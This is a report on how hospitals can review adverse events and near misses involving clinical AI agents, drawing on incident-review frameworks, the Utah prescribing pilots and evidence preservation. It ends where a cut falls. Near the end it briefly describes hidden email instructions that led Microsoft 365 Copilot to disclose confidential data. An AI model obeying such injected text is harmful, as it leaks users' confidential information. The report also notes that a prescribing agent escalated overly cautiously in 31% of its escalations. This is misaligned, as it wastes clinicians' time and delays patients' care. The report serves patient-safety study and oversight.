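# Reviewing the performance of clinical AI agents after adverse events and near misses

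## Clinical AI agents and the ways hospitals review harm

A clinical AI agent is software that carries out a task in a patient's care over several steps and can use tools, for example to read a record, send a message or prepare an order. After care harms a patient, or nearly does, hospitals review the event to learn what happened, why, and what should change. They developed the methods for this post hoc review to examine care given by people. When an agent was involved, reviewers also have to establish what it did and why, how it and the clinicians affected each other, whether actions came in time, and whether the agent called for a human when it should have.

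In an invented case, a hospital clinic uses an agent to renew repeat prescriptions. The agent confirms that a woman has a valid prescription for metformin, a diabetes drug, asks her a few questions and renews the prescription. A blood test the month before had shown that her kidneys were failing, which makes metformin dangerous, but the clinic had never connected the agent to the laboratory system. A nurse glances at the agent's summary, which lists no problems, and moves on. A week later the woman is in intensive care with acid building up in her blood.

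Reviewers will see in the agent's log that it renewed the drug, but the reason it did so is that somebody decided not to build a connection. The nurse relied on the summary, and the clinic had a month to act on the blood test. The agent had no grounds for calling a physician because it had no result to apply a rule to.

Hospitals have published few reviews of agents that acted on their own. Much of the evidence comes from related systems: decision support, tools that draft notes and messages, and triage chatbots.

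### Agents, prediction models and chatbots

A prediction model takes data about a patient and returns an estimate, such as the risk that she will deteriorate overnight. A simple chatbot answers a question in text. In both cases, a person must act on the output before it affects the patient.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, counted a system as an agent if it had at least one of four properties: it works in several steps, with earlier outputs shaping later ones; it calls on outside tools or databases; it keeps a memory of the task; or it divides the work among several modules. They excluded systems that only predict or answer single questions. This test is fairly loose, since memory alone can satisfy it. Reviewers of harm need a narrower definition that requires both several steps and the power to act through tools, because it identifies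 the systems whose actions somebody will have to explain. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, add that the object of interest may now be a sequence of models, data sources, tools and human interventions rather than one model with one output. "The AI" in an incident report can therefore mean any of several components.

Most of the 223 studies that Xu and colleagues surveyed tested agents on benchmarks or in controlled settings. The clearest examples in real use in 2026 come from Utah, where a "regulatory sandbox" lets state officials waive certain laws so a company can test a new technology. Patients reach these agents online, outside any hospital.

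Doctronic renews existing prescriptions from a list of about 190 medicines. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes how the system confirms the patient's identity, asks about prescriptions and medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or transfers the patient to a doctor. The pilot is designed to loosen supervision in stages. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an essay by the physician Azra Bihorac, each group of medicines starts with 250 requests that the company's physicians check before the pharmacy receives a prescription. For another 1,000, they check the agent's decisions only afterwards. After that, the agent works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. In July 2026 physicians were still reviewing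 every order. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page also places the pilot in a first phase, in which a licensed practitioner must authorize each request.

Nolla writes new prescriptions, but only for eight topical acne medicines. The patient scans her face and fills in a medical history, and the software scores the acne, picks a treatment and sends the prescription. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are sent, reviews those for the next 400 weekly after they are sent, and then spot-checks at least 10% each month.

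A third kind of agent plans treatment. Expect Fitness assigns diagnosis codes from a questionnaire and drafts home exercise plans for pelvic floor disorders. Physical therapists review the plans in the initial phase (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026).

Anyone reviewing a case from one of these pilots would need to know which stage applied at the time. A wrong prescription sent out in the first stage would mean that a physician's check had failed, since physicians don't review prescriptions until afterwards in the second stage. Hospitals will soon face the same problem. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health have signed agreements with the state to test AI tools and report their findings.

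### Adverse events and near misses

An adverse event is harm to a patient that results from care, or from care not given. In the invented case, the woman's illness is an adverse event, but her kidney failure is not if disease alone caused it. A near miss is an event that could have harmed a patient but did not, by chance or because someone caught it. If a pharmacist had noticed the kidney result and refused to dispense the metformin, the case would have been a near miss, even though the agent had the same fault.

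NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* uses one term, "patient safety incident", for both adverse events and near misses. It defines this as an unintended or unexpected event, including an omission, that could have harmed or did harm one or more patients. Including omissions matters because an agent can harm a patient by failing to call anyone. Staff find near misses easier to discuss with reviewers because they feel less guilt and shame over them.

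### Four established methods

The morbidity and mortality conference is a regular meeting at which clinicians discuss cases with bad outcomes to learn from them. Typically the members of one department attend, a colleague presents the patient's illness and treatment, and the others question the decisions. The meeting mostly serves to teach, though sometimes someone is also given a task to carry out. It works well for reviewing clinical judgement. In the metformin case, the doctors would quickly agree that somebody should have looked at the kidney result, but perhaps nobody in the room would know which data the agent received. Researchers have proposed a version for AI systems, the AI Morbidity and Mortality framework.

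Root cause analysis is a team investigation that came from industry. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required it since 1997 for its most serious category of events, such as surgery on the wrong site. PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis* (2019) describes the procedure. Investigators reconstruct the event from records and interviews, and a team from several disciplines then looks for active and latent errors. Active errors occur when people interact with the system, as when a nurse sends the wrong patient to a procedure. Latent errors are the hidden problems that made the active errors likely.

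PSNet illustrates root cause analysis with the case of a patient who underwent a heart procedure meant for someone with a similar name. The hospital looked beyond the nurse who sent her without a consent form and found 17 distinct errors. For example, the scheduling system identified patients by name rather than record number, and a junior doctor suspected the mistake but kept quiet because the procedure had reached a delicate point. A root cause analysis produces a list of causes and corrective actions, though safety researchers dispute how well these prevent a recurrence. A 2015 revision, RCA2, was meant to strengthen the actions. It also introduced criteria for choosing events, favoured small independent teams and encouraged the study of near misses (Behrhorst, Gale and Van, 2025, *The Evolution of Root Cause Analysis*).

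The London Protocol has a similar scope but rejects the idea of a root cause. In its 2024 revision, *Systems Analysis of Clinical Incidents*, Vincent, Adams and colleagues argue that the phrase implies one cause, or a few, when reviewers usually find a chain of events and many conditions that combined in unexpected ways. They also argue that the phrase directs attention to the past, and they want reviewers to use the incident to learn about the system and its future risks.

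Vincent and colleagues set the minimum team at two people: one who knows the clinical setting but took no part in the event, and one who knows how to investigate. Neither should manage the staff they interview. The team gathers records, statements and physical items, visits the ward or clinic, and builds a chronology. It then identifies "care management problems", a deliberately neutral term for significant problems in the care, and asks which safeguards failed. Finally, it works back through eight groups of contributory factors: the patient, the individual staff member, the task, technology, the team, the work environment, the organisation and its management, and the wider institutional context. The 2024 revision added technology because they judged that devices, digital applications and AI had changed the working environment enough to need a separate heading.

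The result is a report with recommendations, and the protocol cautions against basing them on a single incident. A team can also use the method for a five- or ten-minute discussion of the main problems.

In the metformin case, the missing laboratory connection would go under technology, the nurse's workload under work environment, and the decision to launch without the connection under management. The framework can therefore cover an agent, but it treats AI mainly as a condition that affects how staff work. An agent that issues a prescription has also delivered some of the care, so reviewers would do better to list its actions among the care management problems too, and ask what made each one likely.

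England's Patient Safety Incident Response Framework is a policy for deciding how to respond to incidents, and it largely lets each organisation choose its methods. It replaced a 2015 framework that set a threshold for "serious incidents". Each organisation now studies its own pattern of incidents and publishes a plan for responding to them. Some events still require a full investigation, including deaths that were more likely than not due to problems in care. For other events, an organisation may choose a lighter response. If it is already working on a known problem and checking that its measures work, it may do no more than record the event and talk with those affected.

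NHS England's *Patient safety learning response toolkit* offers four main responses. In a swarm huddle, staff gather at the site straight after an event to work out what happened. An after action review is a structured discussion of an activity that went notably well or badly. A multidisciplinary team review can examine several incidents together. A patient safety incident investigation is the full inquiry. Each response should lead to safety actions and measures to monitor those actions.

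The approach demands skill that many organisations lack. HSSIB, the national investigation body, found in *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)* that 21,952 staff had enrolled on its introductory course by July 2025 and 6,598 had finished it. For most of them, the course was their only training in the method.

### Blame-free review and accountability

All three written frameworks steer reviewers away from individual fault. Vincent and colleagues accept that discipline is sometimes right but say it "should never be the starting point". NHS England excludes from its framework any activity that apportions blame or determines culpability. The reasoning is partly practical, since staff who fear for their jobs will not describe what they did, and replacing one nurse leaves the conditions that misled her in place for the next.

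People remain accountable when a review is blame-free. NHS England sends questions of culpability to separate processes run by employers, professional regulators, coroners or the police, and it holds the leaders of each provider accountable for the quality of their reviews. In a blame-free review, people still have to explain their decisions, the family still gets an explanation, and someone takes charge of each change, none of which happens in a review without accountability. Behrhorst and colleagues describe how root cause analysis became a "check-the-box" exercise to satisfy accreditors in many hospitals.

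When an agent is involved, a review of the system can more easily turn into a review of an individual. Behrhorst and colleagues contrast "this staff member did not follow protocol", a statement about an individual, with the finding that the protocol was unclear. "The agent missed the kidney result" is also a statement about an individual, although it accuses nobody and sounds like a finding. The finding about the system is that the clinic renewed metformin without kidney results, under an arrangement that a person had approved.

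Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and focus on the most visible person. Each Nolla prescription carries a clinician's name although no person writes it, so a reviewer who starts from the signature may reach someone who made no decision about the patient. Nonalgorithmic, drawing on an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, traces responsibility for an automated renewal through five parties: the developer, a contracted physician who reviewed an earlier batch, the state agency, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service.

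### What agents change for reviewers

An agent may have changed by the time reviewers examine it. A vendor that runs its model on its own servers can change the model, its instructions or its list of permitted drugs, and the hospital may learn of this late or never. Even announced changes complicate a review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical licensing board list several changes to the Doctronic pilot: one drug was removed, the process for certain others was clarified, and the requirements on health records were tightened. Because of these changes, earlier and later renewals came from different systems, although the name stayed the same.

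Running the agent again may not settle the matter either, because a clean repeat is weak evidence that the agent performed correctly the first time. Baydili and colleagues note that the outputs of language models vary with prompt and context. They can also vary when the input is identical, because such a model usually picks each word at random from weighted candidates. Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake in 5% of runs on the same record. Ten repeat runs would then all be free of that mistake about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power), and reviewers would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

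The evidence is also spread across organisations. The hospital has the patient's record, the vendor may have the agent's log, the company behind the model may have other data, and the pharmacy has a record of what it dispensed. Utah's agreement relieved Doctronic of the usual duty to keep and provide each patient's medical record, according to researchers cited in Nonalgorithmic. Investigators in England already struggle with cases that cross organisations. HSSIB found that these investigations often cover only one part of the patient's journey.

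A fault in an agent can also affect many patients. A tired nurse who overlooks a kidney result has probably overlooked only one, but an agent without access to kidney results has the same gap for every patient on metformin. The researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* made this point about Doctronic, whose list includes drugs that need blood tests for safe use, although its public materials do not show that it can see laboratory results. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. Contaminated equipment offers a precedent. Vincent and colleagues mention clinics that reused dental instruments without adequate sterilisation and had to call back several hundred patients for HIV and hepatitis tests. A fault in an agent calls for the same kind of search, because the agent may well have harmed other patients before the first one reviewers hear about.

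### Monitoring and case review

Hospitals and vendors also monitor agents by tracking rates across many patients, such as how often physicians agree with the agent and how often it hands over a case. In a case review, reviewers examine how a single event came about.

The Doctronic pilot has produced both agreement rates and reports of individual cases. Over its first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small, and the physicians worked for the company. The company later claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Nonalgorithmic reports that 13 of the reviewed renewals were flagged for safety concerns and that both reviewing physicians disagreed with the agent in those cases. These findings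 are compatible because an agreement rate counts a disagreement about a dangerous renewal the same as one about the number of tablets. Only someone who reads the 13 cases can tell how serious they were. State officials reviewed each disagreement in their early data and judged the risks generally mild.

Averages also hide errors concentrated in small groups. If an agent is wrong for half of the patients in a group that makes up 1% of its caseload, its overall error rate rises by half a percentage point, which is easy to mistake for noise. A physician's agreement doesn't show that the agent was right, because a physician who checks a renewal on the same screen, without the kidney result, will make the same mistake.

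Case review has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't count the cases that went well. The metformin case alone can't show whether the agent fails once in 50 renewals or once in 50,000, or whether the clinic's doctors did worse before the clinic used it. Case review also misses gradual change. If an agent hands over slightly fewer patients each month, every case may still look fine on its own. Utah officials report that Doctronic is excessively cautious, and case review misses this kind of problem too. Excessive caution leads to needless calls to doctors, which people don't send for review and which show up only in a count.

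If physicians spot-check a random 10% of an agent's prescriptions, they have a 90% chance of missing any single bad one. If a fault produces 20 bad prescriptions in a month, they have only about a 12% chance of missing all of them, provided they recognise the fault when they see it. Spot checks are therefore better suited to finding repeated faults. A rare, severe fault will usually come to light only because a patient, pharmacist or nurse noticed and reported it. Once reviewers have traced one such case to the missing laboratory connection, they can search the monitoring data for every metformin renewal that the agent made without a recent kidney result.

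## How events involving an agent are found and chosen for review

In the invented metformin case, the doctors in intensive care would probably work out that metformin and failing kidneys had made the woman ill. Her chart lists the drug, but nobody would notice the agent's role unless they asked who renewed the prescription. Hospitals find cases like hers through staff reports, patient complaints, chart searches, automatic triggers, vendor notices and scheduled samples of the agent's work, each of which misses different cases.

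### Reports from staff

Most reviews start with a staff report, but staff miss or don't report many events even when no AI is involved. About half of patient safety events go unreported, according to US Office of Inspector General data cited by TechTarget. In *AI Use in Diagnostic Care, Rural Care Access* (2026), the patient safety organisation ECRI ranked failure to recognise and report harm fifth among its ten main concerns for 2026, and a culture of blame eighth. An agent adds another obstacle because the person who notices the harm may not know it was involved.

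*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) describes how Duke Health, an academic health system in North Carolina, handles events involving AI through its ordinary reporting system. Before any event, Duke gives each AI tool a clinical owner and a model owner, who are accountable for its use, and calls for training users in its known risks and in how to report problems. After an event, a member of staff files the usual report and flags it if AI seems to have been involved.

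The flag adds two people to the usual review, an "AI clinical reviewer" (a clinician who understands these tools) and a "central monitor" from the AI governance team. They work with the tool's two owners on the root cause analysis. The clinical reviewer then records the event's details, severity and root cause, the steps to reduce the risk, and the potential for harm, even when nobody was harmed. The owners carry out those steps, and the most severe events go to the leaders of AI governance.

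At Duke, concerns that are not safety events, such as a tool being hard to use or fitting badly into the workday, go to a separate central repository. The repository is useful because repeated small complaints about an agent's summaries may be the first sign of a fault that later harms someone. Duke also uses dashboards to track the frequency, type and severity of problems by tool and location.

Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors centre at the MedStar Health system, calls this kind of flag "a weak solution", according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). MedStar has a similar mechanism, and he accepts that hospitals need one for now. But he expects it to catch little, because staff may blame a problem on something other than the AI or not notice it at all. In simulations he described, 75% of physicians missed an error in an AI-drafted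 reply to a patient. MedStar is therefore working towards recurring assessments of each AI tool, which would not depend on staff suspecting a problem.

Ratwani is right about detection, and Duke has not yet shown otherwise. Economou, who runs Duke's AI evaluation programme, said in March 2026 that it was still introducing the flag, and the white paper includes no count of the events the flag has caught. The objection applies less to the rest of the process, because expert reviewers are useful however a case reaches them. Hospitals also do not have to rely on the reporter's guess. Joyce and colleagues found that some health systems send every report that might involve clinical AI to a specialist. Joyce and colleagues also recommend a searchable inventory of all clinical AI tools.

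A hospital that also held its agents' logs could check every safety report against what the agents had done for that patient. In the metformin case, this check would show a renewal one week before the admission. It would work less well for omissions, because an agent that failed to act may have left no log entry.

### What incident reports leave out

Even when a report reaches reviewers, it often doesn't contain enough information to tell whether AI contributed. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues read 429 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about devices that use AI. They judged 108 (25.2%) to be potentially related to the AI, and 148 (34.5%) had too little information to decide. The true share could therefore be anywhere from about 25% to 60%.

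Later work on the same FDA database found further gaps. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports on about 950 devices and concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for assessing their safety. One blood glucose monitor accounted for 275 reports. Of these, 231 were labelled as malfunctions, but many described user mistakes. In one, a man had used expired test strips. The number of reports therefore doesn't reliably show how safe a device is. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, all 489 recorded adverse events came from 36 of the 691 devices sampled. The other 655 may have worked well, or their users may never have linked a problem to the device.

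The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025) looked at a limited sample of hospital reports from the state's reporting system. Most described AI that prevented or detected a problem, such as by spotting a finding on a scan that a person had missed. Very few described AI as a cause. In one of those, a new program for a monitoring device sent so many notifications that staff were late to identify an urgent finding.

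The Authority cautions that the true number may be higher. Its analysts can miss a case if the report doesn't mention AI or name the software, and staff may not know that a device uses AI. A clinician may also follow a wrong recommendation without anyone noticing the error until much later. The Authority asks reporters to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the narrative, name the product and describe the full context. For an agent, the reporter should also note what it did and when.

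In an ECRI survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, nearly a third had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading. This offers a hint of how much goes unreported, but the figure can't be compared directly with Pennsylvania's, because a wrong output is not in itself an event and people who have seen errors may be more likely to answer such a survey. In August 2026, ECRI opened its own problem reporting network to errors and near misses involving AI (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). All of this evidence comes from devices and other AI tools rather than from agents that act on their own.

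### Complaints, charts, triggers and vendor notices

Patients and families have traditionally been among the first to detect harm, but they can't report an AI tool they don't know about. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) tries to address this by requiring the company to tell patients at the start that they are dealing with AI and may complain to the state, and to give them a phone number or website for doing so. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits manager, reports that each prescription renewal is also marked as AI-generated to alert pharmacists, who can refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician.

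Doctronic must also report any adverse outcome of a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". This leaves a large gap, because a patient who falls ill goes to a hospital, and neither she nor the hospital has much reason to tell an online renewal service. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce noted that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is mildly reassuring, but nobody was systematically checking whether patients were later hospitalized.

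Chart review looks for events in clinicians' notes. Reiter, in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, describes a 2026 study by Olsen and colleagues, who searched Danish psychiatric notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 cases in which a patient's use of a chatbot had caused harm, for example by strengthening delusions. The method covers every patient in the service, including those who would never file a complaint, but it finds only cases in which the patient mentioned the chatbot and a clinician recorded it. With a hospital's own agent, reviewers could instead use the agent's log to identify patients for whom it had acted, then read their charts.

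An automatic trigger is a rule that picks out records for a person to read. For the invented clinic, one rule could select every metformin renewal for a patient with a poor kidney result, and another could select every patient admitted to hospital within two weeks of a renewal. The kidney rule finds only faults that somebody has thought of. The admissions rule can catch unexpected faults, but most of the admissions will be unrelated to the agent. A trigger must also draw on data that the agent lacks, because the kidney rule would find nothing if the clinic ran it on the agent's own inputs.

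When a vendor notifies a hospital of a fault, the hospital then has to find the patients who may have been affected. Such notices are common enough that hospitals need a plan for them. MedTech Dive reports that 60 of 950 FDA-authorised AI devices had been recalled, in 182 recall events, and that about 43% of recalls came in the first year after authorisation. Many administrative and documentation tools fall outside the FDA's authority, so hospitals can't count on a recall for them. Joyce and colleagues want hospitals to require vendors to point out any version change that may affect safety. A notice is of little use, however, unless the hospital can identify the patients for whom the faulty version was used.

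### Near misses specific to agents

The easiest near misses to find are those in which a clinician blocks an unsafe action. For example, an agent prepares a metformin renewal for a man with failing kidneys, and a physician refuses to sign it. A search for overrides will find this refusal, along with many others in which the clinician was merely being careful. Reviewers should save the record promptly, because an agent that learns from overrides may change before anyone examines the case. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) describes agents that use clinicians' overrides in this way.

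An agent may also fail to escalate without causing harm. Suppose a patient tells the agent that her blood pressure tablets make her dizzy, and it renews them without alerting anyone. She happens to see her doctor two days later. Nobody overrode the agent and nobody was hurt, so neither a search of overrides nor an incident report will identify the case. Reviewers have to look through cases the agent did not escalate, and they need a properly drawn sample to estimate how many escalations it missed.

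A third possibility is that an outdated recommendation persists. For example, a specialist might halve a dose while the agent keeps renewing the old one, so the patient takes too much for months without obvious ill effect. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) raised a related worry that renewals without assessment could leave patients on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. Doctronic's protocol partly guards against this. The agent queries Surescripts, a prescription data network, and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. The query won't help if a doctor told the patient to stop the drug and wrote no new prescription.

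Definitions affect how many of these cases appear in the statistics. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes an older analysis of 266 FDA reports, in which 4% were near misses and 66% were hazards with the potential to harm. The researchers counted an event as a near miss only if a user had recognised the danger and stepped in. They would have classed a missed escalation or an outdated dose that did no harm by luck as a hazard. A hospital that used this definition would leave cases out of its near-miss count when its safeguards had failed and only luck had protected the patient.

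Hospitals cannot examine every near miss in depth, so they usually choose by severity and likelihood. For an agent, the number of other patients exposed to the same fault should also weigh heavily. A short discussion may be enough when a nurse catches a wrong dose caused by one typing slip. But if a pharmacist catches an agent's metformin renewal made without a kidney result, the clinic should review it fully, because the agent may have made the same error for other patients.

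### Why harmful cases give no failure rate

To calculate how often an agent renews prescriptions unsafely, reviewers need to know how many renewals it made and how many were unsafe, including those that harmed nobody. Suppose an agent renews 10,000 prescriptions and 100 of the renewals are unsafe. Two patients are harmed, and staff report one of the cases. Reviewers would also have one reported case if 1,000 renewals had been unsafe and most of the patients had escaped harm, or if only two had been unsafe.

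Reviewing only harmful events can also distort the picture of what causes them. In the Macquarie analysis, 82% of all events involved problems acquiring data for the AI, but problems in how people used the devices made up a larger share of harmful events than of events overall. A hospital that studied only harmful events would overestimate the share of user error and underestimate the share of data problems. It might then spend money on training when the more common fault was in a data connection.

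A random sample of the agent's work avoids both problems because outcomes don't affect which cases are chosen. When the number of cases is small, physicians can watch all of them. Reiter describes a 2026 trial by Brodeur and colleagues in which 100 patients used a Google chatbot to prepare for a medical appointment while physicians monitored the sessions. The physicians stopped none, but in three they added safety information or corrected minor errors. Because they watched every session, it is possible to calculate how often they intervened, which can't be done from incident reports alone.

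### Reviewing a first batch in Utah

Utah's pilot applies the same idea to Doctronic's prescription renewals by having physicians review a first batch before any prescription goes out. Under the agreement, Doctronic must report each month how many requests the agent accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed, with separate rates for acceptances and denials. It must also send excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases. Separate rates help because an agent that approved everything and one that refused too much could have the same overall agreement rate.

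Accounts of the pilot disagree about the size of the batch. The agreement refers to 250 patients, but Medical Economics (2026) and the Nonalgorithmic essay refer to 250 decisions in each drug class. Spread evenly over the whole drug list, 250 patients would provide only one or two cases per drug. Accounts also differ on the next stage. According to Healthesystems, physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the fact, whereas Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases.

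In the state's five-month results, physicians also judged 69% of the agent's escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026). When physicians did not approve a renewal that the agent had recommended, they wanted more information, such as a confirming laboratory result.

The agreement rate rose from 91% to the company's figure of 97% after a second round of review. When the first physician did not approve a renewal, a second physician reviewed it, and the 97% counts every case that either of them found appropriate. The second physician must have agreed with the agent in about two-thirds of the disputed cases. As Fierce Healthcare describes it, only the disputed cases got a second review, so the second round could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fairer test would also send a random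 share of the approved renewals to a second physician. The State of Utah uses a different and sensible benchmark, which is how often reviewers agree with each other. It told the licensing board that reviewers agreed with the agent just as often.

Agreement between the physicians and the agent still proves little if neither has seen the patient's laboratory results. The physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the agent had gathered. The agent's protocol includes asking patients about recent changes in their health and whether they have completed the appropriate monitoring tests. A woman on metformin could truthfully answer that she had a blood test last month without knowing what it showed. In its *Policy Memorandum* of May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records.

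Even a flawless batch would not rule out rare faults. If physicians found no unsafe renewals among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. A fault that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 22% chance of turning up in a batch of that size. The chance rises to 71% after 1,250 patients, provided that physicians review every case and recognise the fault.

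The dispute over the pilot is mainly about what should happen after the first batch. In April 2026 the licensing board asked the state to suspend the programme. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a good reason during the first phase, but it will no longer apply once the agent starts sending prescriptions without prior review. Public Citizen, a campaign group, objects that human review then becomes intermittent. The American College of Physicians opposes autonomous renewals until there is adverse-event reporting and independently validated evidence of safety. The state has since begun an independent review of the early results.

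A first batch also tests only the version of the agent in use at the time. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warned in *JAMA Health Forum* that vendors may significantly change a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. A new model, a new data source or an addition to the drug list should therefore trigger a new batch, at least for the patients it affects.

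## Preserving the evidence and reconstructing what the agent did

Some of the evidence is already at risk when the intensive care doctors report the metformin case. The vendor may update the agent, logs may be deleted at the end of their retention period, and new results will change the patient's record. Hospital staff should start saving evidence on the day of the report, before anyone knows whether the agent contributed.

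### What to save, and how soon

Reviewers first need the trace, the time-stamped record of the agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and messages. They also need to know which version of the agent produced it and what the people around the agent could see.

| What to save | What reviewers can learn from it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, including the patient's answers and any data retrieved | What the agent had to work with | The vendor |
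| Outputs, including summaries, messages and orders | What the agent produced | The vendor, and whoever received them |
| Tool calls, with the responses and any errors | Whether the agent tried something and failed, or never tried | The vendor, and the owner of each tool |
| Model version, settings and history of changes | Which system acted that day | The vendor and the model's developer |
| System instructions (the standing text that tells the agent how to behave) and local rules | What the agent's designers wanted it to do | The vendor, and the hospital for rules it set |
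| The patient's record as it stood then | What anyone could have known at the time | The hospital |
| What the screen showed | What a clinician could have noticed | The hospital or the vendor |
| User actions, such as opening, editing or approving | What people did with the output | The hospital or the vendor |

A chart printed a month after the event contains results and corrections that nobody had on the day, so staff need a copy of the record that excludes later entries. They also need a record of what the screen showed, which is just as easy to lose. In the metformin case, the nurse glanced at a summary that listed no problems. Whether she had a warning depends on whether the summary also included the line "kidney function: not available" or left out kidney function altogether. Reviewers can find out only from a screenshot or the display template in use that day.

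Vendors may delete traces quickly. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. These terms date from May 2025 and may have changed, so a hospital should check the current terms for each of its agents before anything goes wrong. Under a 30-day limit, the clinic in the metformin case would have had about three weeks left to save the traces when the woman reached intensive care. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep logs for longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, a description that surely fits prescribing.

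### Forms for clinicians and investigators

Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, divide the recording of a case between the clinicians who notice it and the investigators who follow up. Clinicians fill in 12 fields:

- case title, source of the report, and setting
- AI tool or model, role of the user, and clinical context
- prompt or input, and model output
- expected safe output, meaning what the tool should have produced
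- observed failure, potential harm, and supporting literature

Investigators record who owns the tool, its approved use, its actual use, and whether the hospital had formally deployed it. They also record the tool's version and configuration, the origin and completeness of the data, and whether logs were available. Finally, they note whether monitoring should have caught the event, whether the hospital can fix the problem itself, and whether any gap in the evidence or controls is an institutional weakness.

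One of the five illustrative cases shows how the clinicians' form works. A woman with rheumatoid arthritis asks her new doctor to refill methotrexate at 10 mg a day, the dose printed on her pill bottle. Her old records don't give a frequency. Patients with arthritis normally take the drug weekly, and daily doses can be fatal. Claude Opus 4.7 recommended the daily refill. The form records that recommendation next to the expected safe output, which was to flag the daily dose as a high-risk error and verify it before refilling.

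The form suits this case because the model gave one answer to one prompt and a doctor still had to act on it. All five illustrative cases are like this. An agent may take a dozen actions, but neither form has a field for tool calls. Mui and colleagues write that intake should capture the action taken, but their list of intake fields omits it. They also tell hospitals to preserve the "interface context", which has no field either.

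The intake form has no field for times, and investigators record only whether timestamps were available. A clinician can mention escalation under "expected safe output", as something the tool should have done, but there is no separate place to record whether the agent called a human, whom it called, and whether that person answered. For an agent that takes actions, a hospital should add one row per action, with the time, the tool it used, what it sent, what came back and who approved it. The hospital should also add a separate entry for calls to humans and fill it in even if there were none, because a blank could mean that the agent called nobody or that the reviewer didn't look.

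Mui and colleagues allow investigators to finish a review even when technical details are missing. Investigators report missing logs or an unknown model version as limitations and, where relevant, as weaknesses that need corrective action. This is sensible, since a hospital that waited for a complete technical file might never finish its review.

### What investigators need to explain a run

Ezell and colleagues start from the possible causes of an agent incident and work out what evidence would help to confirm or exclude each one. They sort the causes into three groups:

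- System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include its training, its system instructions and its "scaffolding", the ordinary software that passes information between the model, the user and the tools.
- Contextual factors come from the particular use, such as an unclear task, a tool that is down, or missing or false information.
- Cognitive errors are visible breakdowns in what the agent did with its inputs. It may overlook something, misinterpret it, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one badly. Ezell and colleagues use the term to describe behaviour and don't assume that agents think as people do.

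The missing kidney result in the metformin case is a contextual factor. If the result had been in the agent's input and the agent had renewed the drug anyway, it would be a cognitive error. Reviewers can tell the two apart quickly, but only if the saved trace includes the full input.

The evidence also falls into three categories: activity logs, system documentation and access to the system, and information about the tools. Change logs mainly help reviewers identify system factors, while the user's prompts and the state of the tools help them identify contextual factors. The agent's outputs, actions, timestamps and written reasoning can help with all three groups of factors, so a hospital that can get only part of this evidence should ask for these records and the agent's inputs first.

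Tool errors deserve particular care because a log may omit them. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer support agent that looks up each customer's order history but sometimes hits a limit on the number of requests and gives generic advice instead. A clinical agent might likewise renew metformin without seeing laboratory results because the laboratory system timed out. If the log contains only successful calls, reviewers can't tell whether the connection failed or the agent never had one, and the hospital would need a different fix in each case.

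Public information may not be enough to explain why an agent failed. Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, disclose confidential data. From the published accounts, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a trusted request or had identified them and complied anyway. They concluded that investigators would need the detailed logs, the model's reasoning text and the record of changes to Microsoft's defences.

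### When the vendor holds the trace

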